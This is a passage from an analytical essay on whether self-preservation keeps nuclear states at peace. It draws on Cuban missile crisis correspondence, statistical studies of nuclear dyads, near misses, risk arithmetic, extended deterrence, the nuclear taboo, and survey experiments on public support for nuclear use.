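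Castro objected that Khrushchev had misread him. *Cable from Soviet Ambassador to Cuba Alekseev to USSR Foreign Ministry* (Alekseev, 1962) records him saying that he had meant a strike only after an attack on Cuba, when Soviet soldiers would be dying alongside Cubans. Alekseev answered that the translation was correct and that Moscow had understood the condition. Thirty years later, Alekseev told a conference in Havana that his Spanish had been imperfect and might have misled Khrushchev. The published text of Castro's letter supports Castro on the condition. It also supports Khrushchev's main point, because Castro wanted a nuclear response to a conventional invasion, before the Americans had used any nuclear weapons.

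Castro's advice may not have been irrational. He expected that an invasion would lead to nuclear war whatever the Soviet Union did. If he was right, the only choice was who would fire first, and his reasoning resembles Schelling's burglar story. In another letter, dated 31 October, he explained that an aggressor who could choose when to use such fast and destructive weapons would have a considerable advantage. His fear of an attack was not foolish either. According to The National Interest, the United States probably would have invaded at the end of October without a settlement.

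His belief in the value of striking first was much weaker. The United States had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union in 1962, and enough would have survived a Soviet first strike to devastate the country in return. That puts the Soviet Union close to the bottom row of the earlier table of pre-emption thresholds, where striking first doesn't make a nation any safer.

Castro knew that even a successful strike wouldn't have saved Cuba. *Fidel Castro—Nikita Khrushchev Messages During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962* quotes his letter of 31 October, in which he told Khrushchev that the Cubans had known a nuclear war would annihilate them but had not asked him to withdraw the missiles or yield. At the Havana conference in 1992, he recalled that everyone in Cuba had been resigned to disappearing. He also said he would have approved using short-range nuclear weapons against an American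 attack (Los Angeles Times, 1992).

So Castro fell short of what the argument requires mainly in his goals. If the Americans invaded, he put resistance and the wider socialist cause above the survival of the Cuban people. He had some reason to overstate this to Khrushchev, whose resolve he wanted to stiffen, but he repeated the point for decades after any such reason had gone.

Castro's preferences don't refute the argument, because he didn't control the nuclear weapons in Cuba and wouldn't have met its second assumption if he had. Khrushchev did control them, had the same facts, and put survival first. Castro's letter alarmed him and may even have hurried him towards a settlement. But the result depended on which of the two men controlled the missiles.

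### Why "all parties" is a demanding phrase

The argument requires every nation with catastrophic technology to meet its assumptions. Nine states now have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, France, Britain, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. If each has a 99 per cent chance of meeting the assumptions, and the chances are independent, the probability that all nine do is 0.99⁹, or about 91 per cent.

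| Chance that each state meets the assumptions | Chance that all nine do |
|---|---|
| 90% | 39% |
| 95% | 63% |
| 99% | 91% |
| 99.9% | 99.1% |

Even 99 per cent may be too high, because a state has to avoid bad reasoning, false beliefs and goals above survival. If each state had a separate 99 per cent chance of avoiding each of these, its chance of avoiding all three would be about 97 per cent, and the chance that all nine states would do so would be about 76 per cent. Mearsheimer and Rosato's conclusion that most states are rational most of the time could be true and still be far too weak to support the argument.

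These figures aren't probabilities of war, because a reckless leader may never face a crisis, or his generals may restrain him. The governments' chances may also not be independent. If the same crisis or mistaken idea tends to affect several governments at once, the chance that all nine meet the assumptions is higher than the table shows, but several may fail to meet them together.

A government must also act on its beliefs about the others. With the same 99 per cent figure, each of the nine should think there is nearly an 8 per cent chance that at least one of the other eight falls short. In the earlier arms race example, a 2 per cent chance of facing an aggressive rival was enough to make some peaceful governments arm, which gave others a reason to arm too. So cooperation can still fail because governments doubt one another, even if all nine are rational and want to survive.

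## What does the record since 1945 show, and how do small risks add up?

No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, although some leaders have had short horizons and false beliefs, and most have had reasons to doubt their rivals. This record is probably the best evidence for the argument about self-preservation. But it supports the argument only if nuclear weapons are what made governments careful and 80 years is long enough to distinguish safety from luck.

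### Did nuclear weapons keep the peace?

In *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* (1988), the political scientist Mueller argued that the United States and the Soviet Union would probably have stayed at peace without nuclear weapons. The Second World War had killed some 50 million people, and leaders who remembered it didn't want another. Both countries were satisfied victors, each dominant in its own part of the world. Soviet ideology favoured revolution and subversion over a direct war with the West. Both governments also believed that a small war could easily grow into an intolerable one, even if nobody used nuclear weapons.

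Mueller doubted that American nuclear weapons kept the Soviet army out of Western Europe. Stalin knew what American industry could produce, because the United States had sent him 409,526 trucks and over half a pound of food a day for every Soviet soldier. If he had overrun Western Europe, he would have been in Japan's position after Pearl Harbor, with large gains but no way to stop the United States from mobilising against him. Mueller compared nuclear and conventional war to jumping from the 50th floor and the 5th. Jumping from the 50th is more terrifying, but anyone even slightly satisfied with life is unlikely to do either.

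Jervis, in *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons*, replied that nuclear and conventional war differ more than Mueller allowed. Most Germans and Japanese survived the Second World War and many later prospered, whereas a society might never recover from a nuclear war. Unlike the Second World War, an all-out nuclear war would have no winner, and it could end within hours, leaving no time to negotiate once the damage became clear. Without nuclear weapons, Jervis thought, governments would keep looking for ways to win quickly and with few losses, as Germany did in 1939 and 1940 and Israel did in 1967.

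Japan's decision to go to war in 1941 supports Jervis, because its leaders knew they would probably lose a long war and hoped for a short one. Even if Mueller is right, self-preservation matters, since fear of a ruinous war is central to his explanation too. His point about satisfied powers is a bigger problem for the argument. If the superpowers kept the peace partly because neither badly wanted anything the other held, the Cold War was a fairly easy test of self-preservation. Moral restraint may have helped as well.

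### Comparing pairs of states

Other researchers have used statistics on pairs of states. Rauchhaus (2009), in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, found that the odds of war fell steeply when both states had nuclear weapons and rose when only one did. Pairs of nuclear states also took more risks in minor disputes.

According to Bell and Miller, in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (2015), the earlier work implied that two nuclear states were 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war, which is implausible. In a 2013 article about their replication, they attributed the estimate to a computational error. With what they considered better methods, pairs of nuclear states were not significantly less likely to fight wars, and not significantly more or less likely to have minor clashes. They did find more low-level conflict when only one state had nuclear weapons.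 But *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?* (2023) reanalysed their work and found that nuclear weapons had no reliable emboldening effect, and that other states were less likely to target nuclear-armed ones.

There are too few cases to conclude from a statistically insignificant result that nuclear weapons have no effect. *No paradox here?* (Bailo and Goldsmith, 2021) lists 44 pairs of nuclear states between 1954 and 2010, with 1,115 yearly observations. If India and Pakistan's 1999 conflict was the only war among them, the true risk of war for each pair could still be as high as about 0.4 per cent a year. That isn't obviously low, since military disputes of any kind occurred in only about 0.5 per cent of yearly observations across all pairs of states, and most disputes fall far short of war.

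An average pair of states is also a poor comparison for a pair of nuclear states. Many states acquired nuclear weapons because they had a dangerous rival, whereas Tanzania and Turkey, for example, have little to fight about. On Bailo and Goldsmith's conflict scale, which runs from 0 to 6, pairs of nuclear states average 0.25 and pairs without nuclear weapons average 0.01. This 25-fold difference doesn't measure the effect of the weapons, because it also reflects the rivalries that led states to acquire them.

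### Limited wars between nuclear states

In 1965 the political scientist Glenn Snyder suggested that nuclear weapons might prevent large wars but encourage small ones. If both sides are confident that nobody will start a nuclear war over a border post, either may feel free to attack one. Political scientists call this the stability-instability paradox. A model in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager 2024) supports part of the idea. In the model, conventional war becomes much less likely when one side has an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons. Forces that can survive a first strike and retaliate remove that incentive, so they may make conventional war more likely.

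In Powell's 2015 model, which Bailo and Goldsmith use, small wars have another cause. Using more force improves a country's chance of winning but also raises the risk of nuclear war, so the country with the stronger army may hold back. Suppose Pakistan seizes some mountain posts, and India can respond with a limited attack or an invasion. If the war stays conventional, the limited attack is worth 20 to India and the invasion 50, but the risk of nuclear war is 0.1 per cent for the limited attack and 2 per cent for the invasion. If nuclear war is worth −10,000 to India, the limited attack is worth about 10 on average and the invasion about −151. India therefore chooses the limited attack, and Pakistan can seize the posts without much fear of an invasion.

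India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. By the following spring, Pakistani soldiers had crossed the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir between the two countries, and occupied heights near the Indian town of Kargil. India fought to retake them but kept its forces on its own side of the line. More than 1,000 people died before Pakistan withdrew in July under American pressure. Gerchicoff credits nuclear weapons with preventing a full-scale war. India's army chief said the country's political leaders had wanted international support. Bailo and Goldsmith conclude that the available evidence can't settle the question.

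They also tried to estimate how much India and Pakistan would have fought without the bomb. They combined the records of other pairs of rivals, mainly Egypt and Israel, and Greece and Turkey, weighted to resemble India and Pakistan before 1990, the year they consider Pakistan to have become a nuclear power. After 1990, conflict between India and Pakistan rose well above this estimate. The same method showed no such rise for China and India, or for North Korea and the United States, although the data for North Korea cover only four years after it acquired the bomb. An insurgency in Kashmir that began in the late 1980s could also explain some of the increase between India and Pakistan.

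These studies look only at direct clashes, so they may miss some of the fighting. *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb* (Atwell and Logan, 2026) added a measure of indirect conflict and found that such conflict was significantly more likely between two nuclear states.

*Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow* (Sood, 2026) describes the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 as the most recent in a series of conflicts going back to 1947. On 22 April gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India struck targets in Pakistan-controlled Kashmir and in Punjab, Pakistan's most populous province. Within three days each country was attacking the other's air bases, and they agreed to a ceasefire on 10 May.

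As the argument would predict, neither government launched an all-out war. But they didn't have stable cooperation, since India evidently thought it had something to gain by attacking. India went much further than in 1999 without causing a nuclear war. Both governments may conclude that they can safely go further next time, and neither can know beforehand how far it can go without starting a nuclear war.

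### Two near misses

On 27 October 1962, the day after the date on Castro's letter, American destroyers near Cuba dropped practice depth charges to make the Soviet submarine B-59 surface. The Americans didn't know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. They had told Moscow that the charges were a signal to surface, but the crew apparently never received the message. The submarine was extremely hot and had lost contact with Moscow.

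About 40 years later, Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, said publicly that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might already have started and ordered the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo. Savitsky then consulted the political officer and Vasily Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, and decided to surface. Another Soviet submarine commander doubted Orlov's story. In his own account, from 1997, Arkhipov said the danger came after the submarine had surfaced, when American aircraft flew low over it and fired nearby.

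On either account, the outcome depended on how a few exhausted men interpreted ambiguous signals, and perhaps on Arkhipov being aboard B-59 rather than one of the other three submarines on the mission. Kennedy and Khrushchev both wanted to avoid war, but neither knew what was happening on B-59.

The second case began just after midnight on 26 September 1983, in a bunker south of Moscow. A new satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. Relations were already very bad, because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner on 1 September, killing all 269 people aboard. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had a few minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. He told them it was a false alarm, though he later admitted he hadn't been sure. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had apparently triggered the alarm.

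Petrov didn't control any missiles. If he had reported an attack, his superiors would probably have looked for confirmation from ground radar, and Soviet leaders would still have had to order a launch, so nuclear war was far from certain. But one of his main reasons for doubting the alarm was that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and he wouldn't have had that reason if the same fault had reported 200.

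Near misses like these support Sagan's worry about relying on large organisations, but we can't tell from them how likely war was. If there have been ten incidents, each with a 5 per cent chance of leading to nuclear war, the chance that at least one would do so was about 40 per cent. If each had a 0.5 per cent chance, the combined chance was only about 5 per cent. Historians can count the incidents, but they have no good way to choose between those figures.

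### How small risks add up

Eighty years without nuclear war are compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a yearly risk as high as about 3.7 per cent. If the chance of nuclear war is *p* every year, the chance of avoiding it for 80 years is (1 − *p*)⁸⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.037.

| Yearly risk | Chance of 80 years without nuclear war | Chance of nuclear war in the next 100 years | Years until war is more likely than not |
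|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99% | 1% | about 6,900 |
| 0.1% | 92% | 10% | about 690 |
| 1% | 45% | 63% | 69 |
| 3.7% | 5% | 98% | 19 |

Yearly risks of 0.1 per cent and 1 per cent imply very different futures, but the record since 1945 is only weak evidence for the lower one. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should now think the lower one about twice as likely as the higher.

Rendall (2007), in *Nuclear Weapons and Intergenerational Exploitation*, recounts that in 1960 the scientist and novelist C. P. Snow called it a "statistical fact" that nuclear weapons would go off in war within ten years. Waltz mocked the prediction and implied that fifty-some years were long enough to confirm that deterrence was stable, but Rendall answers that they aren't.

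The table assumes the same risk every year, but the real risk must vary. Rendall notes that Kennedy put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and one in two. If Kennedy was right, that crisis alone carried as much risk of war as 40 to 69 years at a yearly risk of 1 per cent.

### Can survivors trust their own record?

The past may be an unreliable guide for a deeper reason. If a nuclear war had killed everyone, nobody would be here to study the record, so anyone who studies it will find no such war, however high the risk was. In 2010 Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this the "anthropic shadow" and argued that it can lead people to underestimate the risk of extinction.

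The philosopher Teruji Thomas disagrees that this biases the evidence. An example shows why one might doubt it. If half of 1,000 worlds had a yearly extinction risk of 0.1 per cent and half had a risk of 3 per cent, about 462 of the safer worlds and 44 of the more dangerous ones would still have people in them after 80 years. If you knew only that you lived in one of the surviving worlds, there would be about a 91 per cent chance that it was one of the safer ones. Those who believe in the shadow could reply that we have one world, not a random draw from 1,000, and that we were bound to find ourselves alive in it, so our survival is not evidence that the risk was low.

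This dispute matters less for nuclear war than for extinction, because most nuclear wars would leave survivors. Jervis didn't expect even an all-out war to end human life. One way to allow for the shadow is to weight each possible history by how many people would be alive today to look back on it. If a past nuclear war would have left 70 per cent as many people today, the highest yearly risk compatible with the record rises only from 3.7 to about 4.1 per cent. If it would have left 10 per cent as many, the limit rises to about 6.4 per cent.

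### What forecasters expect

Since the record can't settle the size of the risk, researchers have asked people to estimate it. Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, surveyed 110 nuclear experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate predictions. They asked for the probability that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045, and put the question to a sample of the American public too. The last two columns below convert the median answers into a steady yearly risk:

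| Group | Median chance before 2045 | Equivalent yearly risk | Chance over a century at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 5% | 0.26% | 23% |
| Superforecasters | 1% | 0.05% | 5% |
| American public | 10% | 0.53% | 41% |

The forecasts didn't count smaller nuclear wars, so the participants presumably thought the chance of any nuclear use was higher. The less worried participants cited the long success of deterrence and assumed that most nuclear states would act rationally. Their forecasts are therefore weak evidence for the argument about self-preservation, because they partly rely on that argument.

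When asked about specific dangers, the median participant surprisingly didn't raise the forecast for a world in which missile submarines were easier to find, even though secure retaliation relies heavily on them. Perhaps participants expected enough other weapons to survive, or thought a deliberate first strike was a small part of the risk. The median expert thought a secure communications network linking the leaders of all nuclear states would reduce the risk by a quarter, but saw only a 15 per cent chance that governments would create one.

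Earlier surveys gave very different figures. In 2005, the median estimate among 79 security experts was a 20 per cent chance of a nuclear attack within ten years, or about 2.2 per cent a year. No attack occurred, but that doesn't prove the estimate wrong, since it implied an 80 per cent chance of no attack. The 2005 question also covered a single attack, so the two surveys don't show that the risk has fallen.

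In late 2025 the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, asked 447 people what they expected by 2036. According to interez.sk's *450 „expertov" má predpoveď o roku 2036. Ich názor vás nepoteší*, 78.5 per cent expected nobody to use nuclear weapons in a conflict, but 84.6 per cent expected at least one more country or territory to acquire them.

### Leaving the risk to later generations

A risk that is low enough for the people alive today may still be too high for their descendants. Rendall accepts, for the sake of argument, that nuclear weapons make major war much less likely. Each generation then benefits from deterrence until it fails, and every later generation suffers the consequences.

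At a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent, people face a 3 per cent chance of nuclear war over 30 years. They may think this risk is worth accepting in return for protection from a conventional world war. But if the yearly risk stays the same, people born 300 years from now have a 26 per cent chance of inheriting a country that has been through a nuclear war.

Because small risks add up, a government that puts its nation's survival first must decide how far ahead to look. Keeping the weapons may be sensible if it considers only the citizens now alive, but if it considers the nation over many centuries, it has a strong reason to reduce even a small yearly risk. Few governments are likely to be patient enough to act on that reason. With a discount factor of 0.95, which was enough to sustain cooperation in most of the earlier examples, a disaster a century away counts for only 0.6 per cent as much as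 one today.

Rendall doesn't think the United States and Russia can safely give up all their nuclear weapons under present conditions, because neither could reliably commit itself not to rearm during a conflict. He recommends reducing each arsenal to about 200 warheads. Schelling's missile calculations are evidence against this, since they show that smaller forces can be easier to destroy in a surprise attack. Rendall thinks deterrence would be at least as stable with 200 warheads each. Even if it weren't, he thinks states that expect war eventually should favour deep cuts. He would rather have a limited war sooner than an unlimited one later, because more of the burden of deterrence would then fall on the people who benefit from it.

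His claim that nuclear war is almost certain in the long run holds only if the yearly risk does not fall steadily. If the risk were 1 per cent now and halved every 20 years, the total chance of nuclear war would never exceed about 25 per cent. To keep the risk falling, governments would have to keep making their arsenals and their relations safer.

### Nuclear arms control in late 2026

Lately they have been giving up limits instead. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. It allowed each country 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers (Outlook India, *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms Treaty?*, 2026). It also allowed up to 18 inspections a year, but the pandemic halted them in 2020 and Russia's invasion of Ukraine disrupted them further. The two countries hold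 about 86 per cent of the world's nuclear warheads.

Russia offered to keep the main limits for a time after the treaty expired. The Russian newspaper Kommersant, in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), reports that Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. China objects that its arsenal is much smaller than the American and Russian ones. Russia wants future talks to take account of British and French weapons, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát*. France plans to enlarge its arsenal and has said it will stop publishing the size. The American position resembles Fearon's standoff, in which a government goes without an agreement in the hope of better terms, though the US may also doubt that a treaty without China would be worth having.

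On 19 November 2026, Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had said the same in 1985, and two years later they signed a treaty that eliminated a class of missiles and provided for inspections. *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the Shenzhen declaration promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but gave no timetable. The leaders announced no negotiations to limit their weapons, and Putin said that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration.

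## Are compassion and loyalty to allies really unnecessary?

In the Shenzhen declaration, three nuclear powers addressed war among themselves. Poland and South Korea have no nuclear weapons and rely on the United States to retaliate on their behalf. If the argument about self-preservation is right, peace doesn't depend on whether nuclear powers stay loyal to allies like these or feel compassion for other countries' citizens.

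### Risking one's own cities for an ally

Extended deterrence is a promise to retaliate for an attack on an ally. It is harder to believe than a promise to retaliate for an attack on oneself, because the protector would have to put its own intact cities at risk. In 1961, a year after France tested its own bomb, the French president, Charles de Gaulle, asked Kennedy whether the United States would really trade New York for Paris.

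Suppose that a protector would suffer a loss of 20, mostly in trade and military bases, if it lost an ally. Defending the ally would bring a 5 per cent risk of a nuclear war, which would be a loss of 1,000 for the protector. The average loss from defending is therefore 50, so a protector that counted only its own losses would stand aside. A loyal protector would count breaking its word as a further loss of 40, which would raise the loss from standing aside to 60, so it would fight.

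If the protector stands aside, the ally may lose its independence, but the two nuclear powers remain at peace. Loyalty can even be dangerous. Khrushchev put Soviet survival first when he rejected Castro's advice in 1962, and a Soviet leader more devoted to Cuba might have taken it. So nuclear powers don't need loyalty to avoid fighting each other in a particular crisis. The difficulty comes afterwards, when other allies see what happened and decide how to protect themselves.

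### Selfish reasons to keep the promise

A protector may worry about those other allies for purely selfish reasons. If it expected to lose a further 40 because they would make terms with the enemy, it would lose 60 in total by standing aside, so it would fight, as the loyal protector would. But protecting its reputation would not justify every risk. If the risk of nuclear war rose to 10 per cent, it would lose 100 on average by defending the ally, more than the 60 it would lose by standing aside, so it would stand aside.

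The political scientist Daryl Press also doubted that reputations work this way. In *Calculating Credibility* (2005), he argued that leaders in a crisis judge a threat by the other side's power and interests, and pay little attention to whether it has kept its word. If he is right, a protector gains less than it thinks by fighting for its reputation.

Stationing troops in the ally's territory can help. Schelling wrote in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that the American garrison in West Berlin couldn't stop a Soviet attack, but its soldiers' deaths would make it very hard for Washington not to respond. The United States has kept about 28,500 troops in South Korea in recent years. Dan Reiter and Paul Poast argued in 2021 that small garrisons are poor deterrents, because an attacker may win before reinforcements arrive, and soldiers' deaths don't force a government into war. A larger force deters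 better because it might defeat an invasion without nuclear weapons. If that cut the risk of nuclear war from 5 to 1 per cent, the expected loss from nuclear war would fall to 10, and the protector might fight just to avoid losing the ally.

Even a small chance that the protector would retaliate can deter an enemy. In the earlier game, 2 per cent was enough. Allies want much more certainty. Denis Healey, Britain's defence secretary in the 1960s, reckoned that it took only 5 per cent credibility to deter the Russians but 95 per cent to reassure the Europeans. A guarantee can therefore prevent an attack and still leave the ally wanting its own bomb.

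### Doubts in Europe and South Korea

European governments began to discuss alternatives openly after Donald Trump returned to office in 2025. That February Friedrich Merz, about to become Germany's chancellor, called for talks with Britain and France about nuclear protection. In March the French president, Emmanuel Macron, opened a debate on using French weapons to protect other European countries, and the Polish prime minister, Donald Tusk, told parliament that Poland should look at options involving nuclear weapons. In July Britain and France agreed to coordinate their nuclear forces. In January 2026 Trump's threats over Greenland, which belongs to NATO ally Denmark, added to the doubts. In March 2026 Macron offered several European countries closer nuclear cooperation, including temporary deployments of French nuclear-capable aircraft.

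Macron reserved the decision to use France's nuclear weapons for the French president alone, so Polish leaders would have to judge whether that president would risk France's destruction to defend Poland. France is closer to Poland than the United States is and has more to lose if Russia dominates Europe, which makes a French promise easier to believe in one respect. But France has far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States to back that promise.

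South Koreans have a similar worry, because North Korea has tested missiles that appear able to reach American cities. In 2023 President Yoon Suk Yeol said that his country might build its own nuclear weapons if the threat grew. A few months later the United States gave South Korea a larger role in planning for a nuclear crisis, and South Korea reaffirmed its commitment not to build them. In a 2025 poll by the Asan Institute, a research organisation in Seoul, about 76 per cent of South Koreans supported building nuclear weapons. Support tends to fall when pollsters mention consequences such as sanctions. Lee Jae-myung, who became president that June, rejected a South Korean bomb. In January 2026 the American defence strategy called for South Korea to take the main responsibility for deterring the North, with more limited American support.

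South Korea had acted on such doubts before. After the United States withdrew a division of troops in 1971, President Park Chung-hee began a secret nuclear weapons programme. He gave up the programme when American officials threatened to withdraw their support altogether. An ally that doubts a guarantee may therefore seek nuclear weapons, but it may also abandon the effort if it values the guarantee enough to keep it.

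If Germany, Poland, South Korea and Japan all built nuclear weapons, there would be 13 nuclear states instead of nine. If each state had a 99 per cent chance of meeting the two assumptions, the chance that all of them did would fall from about 91 to 88 per cent. The number of pairs of states that might come into conflict would rise from 36 to 78. The new arsenals would probably be small and vulnerable at first, which could tempt a rival to attack early. But Poland's threat to retaliate for the destruction of Warsaw would be easier to believe than an American or French one.

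Countries that can't count on an ally's protection don't always build nuclear weapons. Sweden and Switzerland both considered building them and gave up the idea without any formal American guarantee. Tannenwald (1999) cites both countries in *The Nuclear Taboo* as evidence that something besides American protection has kept the number of nuclear states low.

### The case for a nuclear taboo

The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues that a widely shared belief that using nuclear weapons first is wrong helps explain why no country has used them since 1945. She calls this belief a taboo, and distinguishes it from the fact that the weapons haven't been used. Her best evidence comes from wars in which the enemy had no nuclear weapons, so fear of the enemy's nuclear retaliation can't explain the restraint. The United States didn't use nuclear weapons in Vietnam, although it dropped conventional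 bombs equivalent to dozens of Hiroshimas. Britain didn't use them against Argentina in 1982, and the Soviet Union accepted defeat in Afghanistan without using them.

Tannenwald's later book, *The Nuclear Taboo*, notes that in the 1991 war with Iraq, a small nuclear weapon used on Iraqi troops in the desert would have been militarily useful and wouldn't have killed many civilians. If American leaders held back even there, they were following a rule about the weapon and not just sparing civilians in that attack.

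There are selfish explanations too. A government might worry about its reputation, fear that a Soviet ally would be drawn in, or want to avoid teaching other countries that nuclear weapons win wars. Tannenwald accepts that such considerations matter. She claims only that the record can't be explained without the taboo, not that the taboo explains most of it. She replies to the purely selfish account that leaders often expected these consequences because other people already thought nuclear weapons were wrong.

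The history of the taboo supports her. In the 1950s American leaders expected nuclear weapons to become ordinary, and John Foster Dulles thought small ones would inevitably gain "conventional" status. Tannenwald (2005), in *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, traces the change largely to protest movements, the United Nations and countries without nuclear weapons, which pressed for a ban while the American government resisted. Tannenwald found that a tentative taboo had emerged before the superpowers reached a nuclear stalemate in the 1960s. Its core was the conviction that it is wrong to kill people who aren't fighting. Compassion may therefore have restrained leaders who felt little of it themselves, because they had to deal with voters and foreign governments that did feel it.

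### How many civilians would Americans sacrifice?

Survey experiments suggest that the taboo against using nuclear weapons is weak, at least among the American public. *Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) asked several hundred Americans about destroying a terrorist group's nuclear weapons laboratory. About 19 per cent preferred a nuclear strike when it was as likely to work as a conventional one, and about 51 per cent did when it was twice as likely to work. People who opposed nuclear use mostly feared setting a precedent that other countries might follow against the United States or its allies. That reason is self-interested and requires some long-term judgment.

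In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, Sagan and Valentino (2017) describe a harder choice, which they put to a sample of 620 Americans in 2015. In the scenario, Iran had started a war, and the United States could either invade and lose about 20,000 American soldiers or bomb an Iranian city and kill 100,000 civilians. *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?* reports that 56 per cent preferred the nuclear strike to the invasion. When other participants read that conventional bombs would kill the same number, 67 per cent preferred the strike.

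The 11-point gap suggests some aversion to nuclear weapons themselves. But most people in both groups were willing to kill five civilians for each soldier they saved. According to War on the Rocks, respondents no longer preferred the strike to the invasion when the number of Iranian deaths rose to two million. Even so, Sagan told Stanford News (2017) that 60 per cent would approve of the strike if the president ordered it.

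*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) varied the death tolls further with 2,957 Americans recruited online. Support for a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 Iranians was 13.8 per cent when the scenario gave no figure for American deaths, and 50 per cent when an invasion would cost 40,000 American lives. Across the same two scenarios, support for a strike that would kill two million rose from 14.8 to 35.9 per cent. About 70 per cent of all choices were for continuing the ground war. But when few American lives were at stake, killing 20 times as many Iranians hardly reduced support for a strike.

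The researchers then offered a second target, where a nuclear attack would kill 100,000, to the people who had considered only the strike that would kill two million. Support for using nuclear weapons rose from 27.6 to 40 per cent, and 169 people who had preferred the ground war switched to the smaller strike. One of them called it "kind of like a bargain". Concern for Iranian lives apparently made some people more willing to use a nuclear weapon, because they compared the smaller strike with the larger one instead of with no strike.

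Participants face no consequences for these answers. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object that such scenarios are fictitious and leave out the political stakes of a real decision. A president would also hear from allies, generals and lawyers, and would have to live with the result. *Nuclear Shibboleths* objects more broadly that the surveys rest on a theory of norms too weak to explain why governments haven't used nuclear weapons. The surveys are better evidence that the public wouldn't stop a president from using them than that a president would want to.

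### Countries that can't retaliate

None of the targets in these experiments could strike back with nuclear weapons. A researcher who ran similar surveys in the United States and India reports in Lawfare that between 37 and 54 per cent of people supported nuclear use even when a foreign country carried it out. He or she warns that the results might differ if the target also had nuclear weapons. Self-preservation gives a nuclear state much less reason to spare a country that can't threaten it. Tannenwald remarks that small countries without nuclear weapons have only the restraint produced by the taboo to protect them from nuclear attack.

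The argument about self-preservation covers only the nations that hold the technology, and they can be at peace with each other while great harm comes to everyone else. The Vietnam War took place during the long peace between the superpowers. The United States exploded 67 nuclear devices in the Marshall Islands between 1946 and 1958, and fallout from one of them in 1954 burned people on nearby islands. No nuclear state was at war with another at the time, and the islanders could not retaliate.

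Fear of nuclear war can also leave a weaker country with less help. Ukraine agreed in 1994 to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory, and Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full invasion in 2022. *Is Nuclear Deterrence Ethical and Legal?* argues that Vladimir Putin has been threatening enough to deter Western governments from intervening more directly. Russia and NATO avoided a war with each other, as the argument from self-preservation would predict, but this restraint left Ukrainians with less help against the invasion.

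Countries without nuclear weapons have tried to turn the taboo into law. About 70 have ratified a 2017 treaty that bans possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons. No country that has nuclear weapons, or relies on nuclear deterrence for its security, has joined.

### Trust without goodwill

If nuclear states can't count on each other's compassion, they still need some way to trust each other. The political scientist Andrew Kydd showed how self-interested states might do so. In his model, a state's trust in a rival is its estimate of the chance that the rival is peaceful, meaning that the rival would rather return cooperation than exploit it. A state can be peaceful in this sense without being kind, simply because it has nothing to gain by cheating.

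Two states deal with each other twice, first over a smaller issue and then over a larger one, and neither knows whether the other is peaceful or hostile. On the second issue, mutual cooperation is worth 2 to a peaceful state, and exploiting a cooperative rival is worth 1. For a hostile state, these two values are reversed. For both types, mutual defection is worth 0 and being exploited is worth −1. On the first issue, each of these values is multiplied by *s*, the size of that issue relative to the second.

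Let *t* be each side's trust in the other. If both sides treat cooperation on the first issue as proof of peaceful intentions, a peaceful state expects *t*(2*s* + 2) − (1 − *t*)*s* from cooperating and *ts* from defecting. A hostile state expects *t*(*s* + 2) − (1 − *t*)*s* from pretending to be peaceful and 2*ts* from defecting at once. With trust of one third, the totals are:

| Size of first issue (*s*) | Peaceful state cooperates | Peaceful state defects | Hostile state pretends | Hostile state defects |
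|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 1.00 | −0.33 | 2.00 |

When the first issue is small, a hostile state does better by pretending to be peaceful, so the other side can't tell from its cooperation which kind of state it is. When the issue is very large, even a peaceful state is too afraid to cooperate. When the issue is between these sizes, as in the middle row, only a peaceful state cooperates, so each side learns whether the other is peaceful or hostile. This works because both kinds of state lose equally from being exploited, but a hostile state that cooperates also gives up a chance to exploit its rival.

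When trust (*t*) is below one half, cooperation is a reliable signal if *s* is between 2*t* and 2*t* ÷ (1 − 2*t*). The range is 0.67 to 2 when trust is one third, and 0.20 to 0.25 when trust is 10 per cent. Kydd concluded that peaceful states can always find a suitable first step, however little they trust each other. But the range is very narrow when trust is low, and real governments would have to find it without knowing the numbers.

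Kydd applied the theory to Mikhail Gorbachev, who announced in December 1988 that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 and withdraw tank divisions from Eastern Europe. A government planning to attack Western Europe would have been reluctant to give up those tanks. The Soviet Union could take the risk partly because its nuclear weapons still protected it.

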